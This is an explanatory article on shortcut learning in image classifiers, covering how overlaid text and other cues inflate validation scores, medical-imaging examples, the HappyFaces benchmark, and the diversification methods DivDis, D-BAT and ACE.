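A classifier that relies only on overlaid text has no basis for labeling an image without it. It might label such images at random or give them all the same label, as the zebra model did when it labeled all the clean images as horses. In the second case, *A*<sub>none</sub> is the share of text-free images that really have that label. It would be 50% in a balanced set but 90% if nine-tenths of the images were horses, which would make the classifier look much better than it is.

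### A random split copies the shortcut

A randomly drawn validation set has the same expected mix rate as the rest of the collection. If the collection has no conflict images, neither does the validation set.

Cross-validation doesn't reveal this gap. It divides the collection into several parts, often five, and trains the classifier once for each part, leaving that part out for scoring. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, point out that any bias from the way a hospital acquired its data will be spread equally over all the parts. So five nearly identical scores are evidence that the result is stable within the collection, but not that it will hold outside it.

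*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) gives an extreme example from a benchmark for pneumonia in children. Its classifier received only properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, size and JPEG settings, and no pixels. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation on the training images, but only 0.496 on the benchmark's official test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing between two classes gives 0.5. If someone pooled the two sets and split them again at random, images with the same file properties could end up in both the new training set and the new test set, and the test set would no longer expose the problem.

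A larger validation set from the same collection doesn't close the gap between validation and test accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±0.6 percentage points with 1,000 validation images and about ±0.06 with 100,000. The larger set gives a more precise estimate, but still of accuracy on the original collection's mix of images, which differs from the test set's.

Ong Ly and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,095 chest radiographs. Its AUC was 0.85 on held-out images from that collection and 0.73 on radiographs from CheXpert, another large collection. When they trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together and tested on the NIH images, the AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for training on either collection alone. Adding images from a second hospital made almost no difference here, although it is more likely than adding images from the first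 to stop a network from relying on a shortcut.

### Choosing a model by its validation score

When a developer chooses between two versions of a classifier by validation score, the one that relies more on text will win whenever

(1 − *m*) × (its gain on agreeing images) > *m* × (its loss on conflict images).

At *m* = 0.01, a gain of one point on agreeing images outweighs a loss of up to 99 points on conflict images. Given the figures in the earlier table, a developer would choose the pure text reader over the classifier that ignores text unless conflict images made up more than 5% of the validation set. At *m* = 0, performance on conflict images does not affect the choice.

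*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 98% of images show cows on grass. A model that predicts "cow" whenever it detects grass can have a mean accuracy of 98% and still miss every cow on a road. The paper recommends reporting worst-group accuracy instead, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when images are grouped by label and cue (smiling with the word HAPPY, smiling with the word SAD, and so on).

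The same problem affects early stopping, which means ending training once the validation score stops improving. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with land and water backgrounds. Partway through, accuracy on conflicting validation images was still rising, but accuracy on agreeing ones fell for many epochs (passes through the training set) before recovering. Average accuracy fell too. A developer who stopped at that dip would keep a network that was only starting to rely less on the background. This can't happen under complete correlation, because there are no conflicting images to reduce the network's reliance on the background.

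They then tried several methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts, each with a range of settings. When they chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was no better than with ordinary training, and sometimes worse. They measure this loss with the "price of unawareness", which is the best worst-group accuracy a method could have reached divided by the worst-group accuracy it reaches with the settings chosen by average accuracy. If the best settings would give 80% and the chosen settings give 50%, the price is 1.6.

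*Change is Hard* (2023) cites an earlier finding that selecting models by average validation accuracy can lower worst-group test accuracy by more than 20%. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, many methods that try to infer the groups do worse than ordinary training when average accuracy is used to decide when to stop training.

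Choosing by validation score can still work, because a better network is often better on both matched and shifted images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) argues that the two can also move in opposite directions, and quotes a large earlier study that observed no such trade-off. It finds that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, which fits the formula. A pure text reader scores higher than the 95% classifier on a test set with *m* = 0.03, but much lower at *m* = 0.5. The pattern also depended on labelling errors in the Colored MNIST experiments of *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), where matched and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

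### Ten conflict images are too few

Scoring the conflict images separately could remedy this, but a validation set of 1,000 images with *m* = 0.01 contains only about 10 of them on average, and a random draw could easily contain 5 or 16.

Suppose the classifier gets 3 out of 10 conflict images right. The usual 95% interval for its true accuracy on such images runs from about 7% to 65%, so it might rely on text almost completely, or it might recognise the picture in most of them. Reducing the uncertainty to about 10 points either way would take roughly 80 conflict images, or 8,000 validation images at this mix rate. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 32,000 validation images. It would be much less work to collect or make some extra conflict images and report the classifier's score on them separately.

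Small groups also make model selection unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests a correction that can be applied at different layers of a network. On one version of CelebA, the validation score was highest with the correction at layer 1, but the test score was highest at layer 6, so the experimenters selected a worse model. They warn that every image in a small group considerably influences the choice.

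*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) allows for this uncertainty in a stopping rule. Its method improves a classifier in rounds and stops when the validation estimate of worst-group accuracy falls more than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

below its best value so far, *p*, where *n* is the size of the smallest group. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this comes to 0.28. The rule would then ignore any fall of less than 28 points, which is sensible with so little data but leaves the developer with hardly any information about when to stop.

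### Chest radiographs with matching and reversed symbols

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, added a cue to radiographs and then reversed it. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and gave each finding its own watermark symbol. Each training image had a 90% chance of being marked. A marked image had a 90% chance of getting the symbols for all the findings the patient had, and otherwise got the symbols for all the findings the patient didn't have. As a result, the symbols matched the findings in about 81% of images and contradicted them in 9%, and the remaining 10% were unmarked.

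The test images were 234 CheXpert radiographs that three radiologists had labelled by consensus. For each finding, Palepu and Beam made one test set with the symbol on every image that had the finding, and another with the symbol on every image that didn't.

The table shows the AUC for networks trained on the marked images, averaged over the five findings. The AUC is the chance that a network scores a radiograph with the finding higher than one without it. Fine-tuning means further training, here on a small sample of unmarked CheXpert images.

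| Network | Matching symbols | No symbols | Reversed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.001 |
| CNN, fine-tuned | 0.992 | 0.814 | 0.012 |
| Image-text model | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.165 |
| Image-text model, fine-tuned | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.648 |

The convolutional network (CNN) was a ResNet-50. After fine-tuning, its AUC was 0.992 with matching symbols and 0.012 with reversed ones. Guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5. With reversed symbols, when a radiograph with the finding was paired with one without it, the network gave the higher score to the one without it in 98.8% of pairs. Its scores therefore still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong order.

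For a score that depends only on whether the mark is present, the AUC formula used earlier for telling hospitals apart gives ½ × (1 + (1 − *m*) − *m*) = 1 − *m*, which is also the accuracy of a pure text reader. This result doesn't hold for classifiers in general. AUC compares pairs of images, and a pair from a mixed test set can contain one agreeing image and one conflict image, so we can't get the AUC of the mixed set by averaging the AUCs from the table.

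Before fine-tuning, the CNN trained with symbols had an AUC of 0.872 on unmarked images, compared with 0.866 for the same network trained only on unmarked images. It had therefore learned the medical evidence just as well, but on marked images the symbol outweighed that evidence. In the two-feature example of gradient starvation, by contrast, the text kept the network from learning much about the picture. The difference is probably due to the unmarked tenth of the training images, on which only the radiograph could help. Some reliance on the symbols was reasonable, since they were right on 90% of marked images, but the network relied on them so heavily that the lungs hardly ever changed the ranking.

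The image-text model learned by matching radiographs with doctors' written reports, a method similar to CLIP's. After fine-tuning, its AUC fell from 0.897 to 0.648 when the symbols were reversed, a much smaller drop than the CNN's. Palepu and Beam suggest that reports are more nuanced than yes-or-no labels, which weakens the link between symbol and label.

But the comparison after fine-tuning favours the image-text model, because it got a new output layer trained only on unmarked images, while the CNN kept the layer that had learned to use the symbols. Before fine-tuning, the image-text model also ranked most pairs the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.165. Much of its advantage seems to be that it was easier to correct. The experiment also can't show whether such models read text in images, because the marks were symbols, not words.

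### When the object isn't there at all

A conflict image still shows an object from one of the labelled classes. A classifier can also fail on an image that contains the cue for a class but not the object, and average accuracy on ordinary test images will not reveal this. For example, every test image labelled "quill" contains a quill. If many of them also contain handwriting and images from other classes do not, a classifier that labels all handwriting "quill" loses no test accuracy by doing so.

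*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "spurious class extension", because the classifier extends the class to images that don't belong in it. The paper distinguishes it from a cue that two classes share. For example, both fireboats and fountains appear with jets of water, but fireboats do so more often, so a classifier may label some fountains "fireboat". An ordinary test set can catch that mistake because it contains fountains.

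They searched ImageNet for such cues by finding patterns that recur within a class and having people check whether each pattern showed the object. They found 322 cues in 233 classes. For each of 100 of the cues, they collected 75 photographs that contained the cue without the object, and they named the collection Spurious ImageNet. They scored classifiers on it by AUC, which is the probability that, for example, a test image of a real quill gets a higher "quill" score than an image of handwriting alone.

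One strong network, a ConvNeXt-L first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, had an AUC of 0.93 for quills but still labelled 71% of the handwriting images "quill" (a caption in the same paper gives 76%). A high AUC is compatible with this many errors because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every quill got a probability of 0.9 and every page of handwriting 0.6, the AUC would be a perfect 1, yet the network would label every page "quill" because no other label could have a higher probability. For hockey pucks, the AUC was 0.69 and the network labelled all 75 images "puck". The puck is often tiny or out of view in ImageNet's pictures, so the network had apparently learned to recognise the players and the rink instead.

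Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already assigned to the class, so these percentages don't estimate how often handwriting in general triggers the label. Handwriting on a page also isn't overlaid text, though the PASCAL VOC tag had the same effect on the picture of a sports car.

### Splitting by source

If text varies between sources, a developer can get a more realistic estimate of test accuracy by keeping whole sources out of training. Leave-source-out validation does this for each source in turn. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues compared it with random splits in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024). They used 103,438 recordings of the heart's electrical activity rather than images, but the same question applies to both.

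Each of five sources was set aside in turn as the final test, and random splits and leave-source-out validation were each used on the other four to predict how well a network would do on it. For a residual network, random splits overestimated the AUC by 0.112 on average, while leave-source-out validation underestimated it by only 0.006. The individual leave-source-out estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.137 against 0.113, so results from one held-out hospital can still be a poor guide to performance at another. For a transformer, random splits were 0.040 too high and leave-source-out estimates 0.030 too low, so the typical error was about the same for both methods. With only five test sources, these figures are rough, but they suggest that splitting by source removes most of the overestimate.

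This method fails when each class comes from its own source, which is when a shortcut is most likely. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) uses a collection in which almost all the scans without a tumour come from one source. Holding out that source would leave almost no tumour-free scans for training.

A source split can also miss a shortcut that several sources share. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on one pair of COVID-positive and COVID-negative collections and tested them on another. They found that differences in patient positioning appeared in both pairs, and that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. A classifier could use any of these to do well on an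 external test. Likewise, if two photo agencies put the same stamp on their horse pictures, a classifier that learns to rely on the stamp in one agency's pictures will pass a test on the other's.

### Other reasons for a gap

The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained lost half their performance on external images. The researchers tested other explanations before blaming shortcuts. Simpler networks had the same gap, so excess capacity wasn't the cause. Different definitions of "positive" didn't explain the gap either, because it remained when the researchers counted an external image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID on it.

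They also swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The predicted log odds of COVID rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the log odds far less. This is good evidence that the markers affected the predictions for those two images, but it doesn't show how much of the overall gap the markers caused.

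Cues other than text can also open a large gap between validation and test accuracy. Ong Ly and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in a COVID collection, which destroys lettering and anatomy but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. A network trained on the shuffled images still had an AUC of 0.80. When a network was trained on the normal images, its AUC fell from 0.99 on its own collection to 0.64 on another hospital's, and differences in brightness could explain much of that drop.

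Leakage, where information about the validation or test images gets into training, can also inflate a score. The brain tumour paper lists three forms: duplicate images on both sides of a split, different images of the same patient on both sides, and the use of test data to choose or adjust a model. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of waste classification and found that 20 split their data image by image, so photographs of the same bottle could end up on both sides. Another nine didn't describe their split. Keeping all the images of one patient or object on the same side fixes this kind of leakage, but not a text shortcut, because different patients at the same hospital have the same markers on their radiographs.

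| Possible cause of the gap | How to check |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to the training images | Compare training and validation scores using the same crops |
| Duplicates, or the same patient or object on both sides | Remove duplicates and split by patient or object |
| Too many choices made on the validation set | Score the final model once on an unused matched test set |
| Different patients, objects or labelling rules | Relabel a sample by one rule and compare text-free images from both sources |
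| Brightness, image size or other source cues | Change only the text and keep everything else fixed |
| Text that covers the object | Cover the same area with agreeing or neutral text |
| A small test set | Calculate an interval for the gap |

Comparing test sets made from the same collection avoids several of these problems. ImageNet-W adds a watermark to existing validation images, and the crossed tests for MEMETECTOR kept the memes fixed while changing the ordinary images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) applies this approach to medical images, using the original test set, a balanced one in which label and cue are unrelated, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images have combinations that were rare in training. If there are two equally common labels and two versions of the cue, the balanced and inverted sets have mix rates of 0.5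 and 0.95. Accuracy should then fall along a straight line as *m* rises. If it clearly doesn't, the sets must differ in something besides their mix rate.

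## When text and picture agree in every training image

The smile collection contains no images in which the text and the expression conflict, so a classifier that relies on the words fits the labels exactly as well as one that relies on the expressions. Ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that relies on the words, but even a training method without that bias would not favor the expressions based on these images.

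The labels leave even more open than that. They fix the answer for a smile marked HAPPY and for an unsmiling face marked SAD, but each kind of conflict image could get either label. Four rules therefore fit the collection perfectly:

| Rule | Smile marked SAD | Unsmiling face marked HAPPY |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the expression | smiling | not smiling |
| Go by the text | not smiling | smiling |
| "Smiling" only if both cues point to it | not smiling | not smiling |
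| "Smiling" if either cue points to it | smiling | smiling |

Researchers call such data underspecified. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the problem with a set of near-optimal classifiers:

*F*<sup>*ε*</sup> = {*f* ∈ *F* : *L<sub>p</sub>*(*f*) ≤ *ε*}.

*F* contains every classifier the network could become, and *L<sub>p</sub>*(*f*) is the average loss of *f* on images from the same source as the training set. When *ε* is small, the members of this set give nearly the same answers on such images, so held-out images from that source can't tell them apart either. If the correlation is incomplete, the text rule has some loss on the conflict images, so a small enough *ε* excludes it, but under complete correlation it stays in the set even at *ε* = 0.

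More images of the same kind don't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for methods that look for features with the same link to the label across several data sources. The number *γ* measures how much the spurious link differs between sources. At *γ* = 0, the intended features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When *γ* is above zero and the variation is rich enough, they become identifiable, and in one structured setting the number of examples needed grows as 1/*γ*², so halving *γ* quadruples it. Ten photo agencies that all write HAPPY on smiling faces are therefore no better than one, but adding an agency that captions its pictures differently could be very useful.

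### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI, an AI safety company, released HappyFaces in 2022. It presented the benchmark as a simplified case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its makers intended. The company pointed out that classifying by expression could also be the mistake, since somebody might have collected the same photographs to train a text reader. A good method should therefore find both possibilities and let a person choose.

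The benchmark has a labelled set, in which text and expression always agree, and an unlabelled set with all four combinations. A validation set contains all four in equal numbers. An algorithm must use the labelled and unlabelled images to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. It gets no information about which combination an unlabelled image belongs to.

The mix rate here describes the unlabelled set. The fewer conflict images an algorithm needs, the better, so the company set two scores:

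- The lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right.
- The average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, expressed as an area under the curve in which perfect performance would be 1. (This area has nothing to do with the AUC that measures how well a classifier ranks images.)

Aligned AI reported a performance of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and an area of 0.903, but had not published its methods at the time. The 0.925 is an average, so it doesn't show how well each classifier did, since 0.99 for text and 0.86 for expressions would give the same result.

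These numbers are less impressive than they look, because an average of 75% is easy to reach. If both classifiers rely on the text, they get 100% on the text task and 50% on the expression task, which averages to 75%. Any pair of identical classifiers that gets all the agreeing images right will have the same average, because the two tasks have opposite correct answers on a conflict image, so any answer is right for exactly one of them. Guessing on the conflict images also gives an average of 75%.

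If a model classifies every agreeing image correctly, an average of 0.925 therefore corresponds to about 85% accuracy on conflict images. That is still a good result when only a tenth of the unlabelled photographs were conflict images. The area includes a mix rate of zero, where none of them are, so even an excellent method should start near 0.75.

The benchmark reveals the text shortcut only because its validation set is balanced, meaning that text and picture conflict in half the images. A validation set drawn from the labelled photographs, where text and picture always agree, would not reveal the shortcut. Developers with an ordinary collection don't have a balanced set. If they did, they could train directly on some of its labelled conflict images.

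### Clustering, Waterbirds and cropping by hand

One reader of Aligned AI's announcement thought the task looked more like clustering (sorting unlabelled data into groups of similar items). As a simple solution, the reader suggested sorting the unlabelled photographs into four clusters, then using the labelled ones to identify cluster A, which matches the HAPPY smiles, and cluster B, which matches the SAD unsmiling faces. The other two clusters are C and D. One classifier answers "happy" for A and C, and the other answers "happy" for A and D. If the clusters are right, one classifier goes by the expression and the other by the text.

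A reader wouldn't expect this method to win, because the clustering step doesn't use the labels. Clustering is also harder at low mix rates. With 10% conflict images, clusters C and D might each contain only 5% of the photographs, and an algorithm that forms four groups could easily separate men from women or dark photographs from light ones instead.

Another reader pointed to a similar dataset, Waterbirds, which contains photographs of birds against land and water backgrounds. In Waterbirds, bird type and background are not completely correlated. According to Lee and colleagues, 240 of its 4,795 training images have the unusual background, a mix rate of 5%. The reader suggested removing these images to get a more natural test of complete correlation. Lee and colleagues built this version and called it Waterbirds-CC.

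HappyFaces also has an easy solution by hand, which is to train one classifier on the part of the photograph with the face and another on the part with the word. Someone considering HappyFaces for a competition asked how to stop entrants from doing this. The reader who had suggested clustering agreed that it would be cheating in a benchmark, but said that a customer buying a safety product would want the product to include such knowledge.

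The benchmark's makers agreed that companies should employ engineers who know their product's field. They meant HappyFaces as a toy model for automatically detecting and correcting unexpected failures in deployed models. In practice, the method would help the engineers who trained and monitor the model.

If a developer already knows about the captions, carefully cropping them out is much simpler than any of the methods below. Automatic methods are more useful for cues that nobody has noticed, though a benchmark with two planted cues can't show how well they find unnoticed ones.

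### Training two classifiers to disagree

Some methods give extra weight to labelled images whose text and picture conflict, but they can't be used here because the training set has no such images. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE instead train two classifiers that must both fit the labelled images but give different answers on unlabelled ones. Two classifiers that read the text in the same way would always agree, so at least one has to use something else.

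Training two ordinary networks from different random starting points isn't enough. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds-CC, both networks had the same bias towards the background, and the better one had a worst-group accuracy of about 36%.

#### DivDis

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, uses one network with two final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Its loss has three parts:

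*L* = *L*<sub>labels</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub> *I*(*ŷ*<sub>1</sub>; *ŷ*<sub>2</sub>) + *λ*<sub>2</sub> *L*<sub>balance</sub>.

*L*<sub>labels</sub> is the usual penalty for wrong predictions on the labelled images, summed over the heads. *I*(*ŷ*<sub>1</sub>; *ŷ*<sub>2</sub>) is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. It is zero if one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. *L*<sub>balance</sub> penalises a head whose predictions on the unlabelled images depart from an expected mix of labels, which stops it from labelling all of them "smiling". The weights *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the strength of these penalties.

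Lee and colleagues ask for the two heads' answers to be independent rather than for maximum disagreement, because one head could reverse every answer the other gives on the unlabelled images while still using the same cue. Reversed answers have high mutual information, since one answer determines the other.

Independence is a strict requirement, though. If each head labels half the images "smiling", their predictions are independent only when they differ on half of the images. At a mix rate of 10%, a correct pair of heads (one for words, one for expressions) differs on only a tenth, so DivDis penalises the pair and pushes the heads to differ also on some images where the text and expression agree.

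In Lee and colleagues' tests of DivDis, about half of the unlabelled birds had the unusual background, which suits the method. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. On Shah and colleagues' images of digits paired with vehicles, it classified over 75% of the vehicles correctly after training on images where the two were completely correlated. Ordinary training and two methods for incomplete correlations did no better than guessing.

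A real collection may have more than two cues, such as a caption, a frame, a background and a face. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label in training. They then measured how well the best head recognised each picture when the four no longer predicted the same label. With four heads, the accuracies were 99.4% for digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for vehicles, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained with the right information reached 68.7% on the vehicles, so DivDis barely found the hardest cue.

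#### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after the other. Their method, D-BAT, starts with an ordinary classifier, which will probably learn the text. It then trains another on the same labels, with an added penalty for agreeing with the finished classifier on unlabelled images. For one unlabelled image, the penalty is

−log(*p*<sub>1</sub>(0) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1) *p*<sub>2</sub>(0)),

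where *p*<sub>1</sub>(0) is the probability that the finished classifier gives to label 0, and so on. The expression inside the brackets is the probability that the two would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give 99% to "smiling", the penalty is 3.92. If the new classifier gives 99% to "not smiling" instead, it falls to 0.02.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where two binary features, such as colour and shape, always agree in training and the finished classifier uses only colour. If the unlabelled data cover the other combinations in the right way, the best new classifier uses only shape.

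The method also worked on several constructed image sets in which the two features agreed in every training image. On digits whose colour matched the label, accuracy rose from 12.3% with ordinary training to 90.2% when the test digits had random colours. It rose from 52.9% to 94.8% on digits paired with clothing, and from 50.0% to 73.3% on digits paired with vehicles. These results used unlabelled images from the same distribution as the test set. When the unlabelled images paired digits with frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, accuracy on the vehicles was only 58.0%.

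Unlabelled images that look different from the labelled ones can also create a new shortcut. Suppose they come from another photo agency, which prints a date on every picture. A classifier could read HAPPY and SAD as usual, but reverse its answer whenever it detects a date. It would fit all the labels and disagree with the text reader on every unlabelled image, while ignoring the faces. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this problem arises whenever telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another cue.

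#### The mix rate decides which method works

D-BAT applies its penalty to every unlabelled image, including those where text and expression agree. A correct pair of classifiers should agree on those images, so it is penalised unless every unlabelled image is a conflict image. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested D-BAT and DivDis on the digit-and-vehicle images with varying proportions of conflict images. DivDis did best when half the images were conflict images, and D-BAT did best when all were. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

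In standard tests, Benoit and colleagues also found that the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining could score up to 20 points lower than the best. Changing the unlabelled data could make one architecture succeed and another do no better than guessing, or the reverse. They saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two classifiers. Four heads did better than two on the collages, but the collages contained four cues by design.

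#### ACE

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) ask the classifiers to disagree only on some of the unlabelled images. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), needs a lower bound on the mix rate, written *b* here. In its basic form, it assumes that the two kinds of conflict image are equally common. For two classifiers, each training step works as follows:

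1. For every unlabelled image, calculate the probability that the first classifier answers 0 and the second answers 1, which is *p*<sub>1</sub>(0) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1). Do the same for the opposite pair of answers.
2. Take the *k* images with the highest probability for each pair of answers, where *k* is *b*/2 times the number of unlabelled images. With 1,000 images and *b* = 0.1, *k* = 50.
3. Treat those pairs of answers as if they were correct labels, and adjust both classifiers to make them more confident.

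If *T*<sub>01</sub> and *T*<sub>10</sub> are the two groups of *k* images, the loss on the unlabelled images is

(1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *T*<sub>01</sub></sub> [ℓ(0 | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *θ*<sub>1</sub>) + ℓ(1 | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *θ*<sub>2</sub>)] + (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*j* ∈ *T*<sub>10</sub></sub> [ℓ(1 | *x<sub>j</sub>*, *θ*<sub>1</sub>) + ℓ(0 | *x<sub>j</sub>*, *θ*<sub>2</sub>)].

*θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are the two classifiers' parameters, and ℓ(*y* | *x*, *θ*) is the negative log of the probability that a classifier with parameters *θ* gives to label *y* for image *x*. Training adds this term to the usual loss on the labelled images. Unlabelled images outside the two groups add nothing to the term, so the classifiers can agree on them without penalty.

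The method therefore amplifies small disagreements. Suppose a smiling face has SAD written on it, and one classifier initially gives "smiling" a probability of 45% while the other gives it 55%. That image may be among the top *k*, in which case training will push the probabilities apart. Fitting the labelled images discourages splits that would also make the classifiers disagree on ordinary images, whose text and expression agree. Daniels and colleagues start with a bound of zero and raise it to *b* during training, so the classifiers begin with only the clearest disagreements.

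We can compare the methods by calculating the penalty each assigns to a correct pair of classifiers, one for words and one for expressions, each 99% confident. The table assumes that the labels and the two kinds of conflict image are balanced. The methods weight their penalties differently, so the penalties are comparable only within a row.

| Penalty on the correct pair | Mix rate 0.1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 1 |
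|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis (mutual information) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE, *b* = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, *b* = 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Daniels and colleagues prove the general version. With ACE, a perfect pair reaches the lowest possible loss as long as the bounds don't exceed the true rates. With DivDis, it does so only when the two cues are independent in the unlabelled data, and with D-BAT, only when they always conflict. But a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct pair, because the classifier that reverses its answer when it detects a date could also reach a very low loss with ACE.

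ACE picks its images within small batches, which makes the bound stricter. Each batch in the experiments had 64 unlabelled images, so *b* = 0.1 means choosing three for each pair of answers. If the true mix rate is also 0.1, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than three conflict images of a given kind, and ACE then has to train the classifiers to disagree on an image whose text and picture agree. This is a good reason to set *b* below the expected mix rate.

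### Results for ACE

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets with complete correlation:

- points on a two-dimensional grid
- digits paired with clothing
- digits paired with vehicles
- Waterbirds-CC
- celebrity photographs in which hair colour matched gender
- pairs of sentences in which negation words went with contradiction

The image sets did not include HappyFaces, and none of them contains captions. The digits paired with vehicles are probably the closest substitute, since a digit is a simple, high-contrast mark beside a picture that is harder to classify.

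They varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 0.1 to 1 and compared accuracy on both cues with that of ordinary training. Averaged over the six datasets, ACE with *b* = 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and worse as the mix rate rose. ACE with *b* = 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as Benoit and colleagues had found.

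The decline with *b* = 0.1 at high mix rates probably occurs because the bound is too low. If half the unlabelled images conflict but the classifiers only have to disagree on a tenth of all unlabelled images, they can meet the bound while still far from separating text from picture. A penalty on the correct pair can't explain the decline, because that penalty stays at 0.04 in the table above.

They also trained on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, in which 5% of the images are conflict images. The table gives accuracy for birds, for backgrounds and for the worst group of birds.

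| Method | Birds | Backgrounds | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, *b* = 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, *b* = 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

ACE clearly identified the background better than DivDis, but its lead on the worst group is small compared with the standard deviation of 8.1 points between DivDis's runs. The D-BAT result looks unfairly low. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training. Daniels and colleagues gave D-BAT's penalty a weight of 0.15 on Waterbirds, although they note that its inventors found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They chose the weight without using labels from the unlabelled set. This rule is fair, but it suits ACE's loss much better than D-BAT's.

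Choosing settings is hard for all these methods, because a model can score perfectly on held-out labelled images by using the text alone. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on such images was a good guide for tuning DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues argue that this measure fails under complete correlation, and in their experiments DivDis's test accuracy was unrelated to its loss on held-out labelled images. For ACE, they add the loss on held-out unlabelled images to the labelled loss, and the sum tracked test accuracy almost perfectly.

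They use the same total loss to estimate the mix rate. A developer runs ACE with a range of bounds and keeps the highest one that doesn't make the loss much worse. This worked very well on the synthetic image sets and moderately well on the bird and celebrity sets, but they chose the cut-off knowing the true mix rates. The two main limits they list are that the method needs a good bound and that the classifiers can disagree because of unrelated features, as in the example with the dates.

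### The labels needed to choose a classifier

Even with a perfect pair of heads, someone has to work out which one is the classifier the developer wanted, usually by labelling a few conflict images and comparing the heads' answers with the labels. Lee and colleagues sort the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, label the top 16, and keep the head that gets more of them right. One label was enough for the digits and vehicles. With four labels, DivDis did better than two methods that trained further on 128 labels.

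A short calculation shows why so few can be enough. Suppose each classifier follows its own cue on 85% of conflict images, which is about what Aligned AI's score of 0.925 implies, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a conflict image, the label favours the right classifier with probability

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97.

With three labels and a majority vote, this rises to about 99.7%.

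Choosing the images at random is less efficient, because labels on agreeing images don't help. At a mix rate of 10%, 16 random images have a 19% chance of containing no conflict image. Choosing the images that a single classifier is least sure about can be worse. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious cue can be confidently wrong where the cue fails. A classifier that reads the text would be quite sure about a smile marked SAD, so the person doing the labelling would never see that photograph.

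Sometimes a person can choose between the two heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues made a heatmap for each head on one labelled image of a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer, but one heatmap highlighted the digit and the other highlighted the vehicle, so anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the right head.

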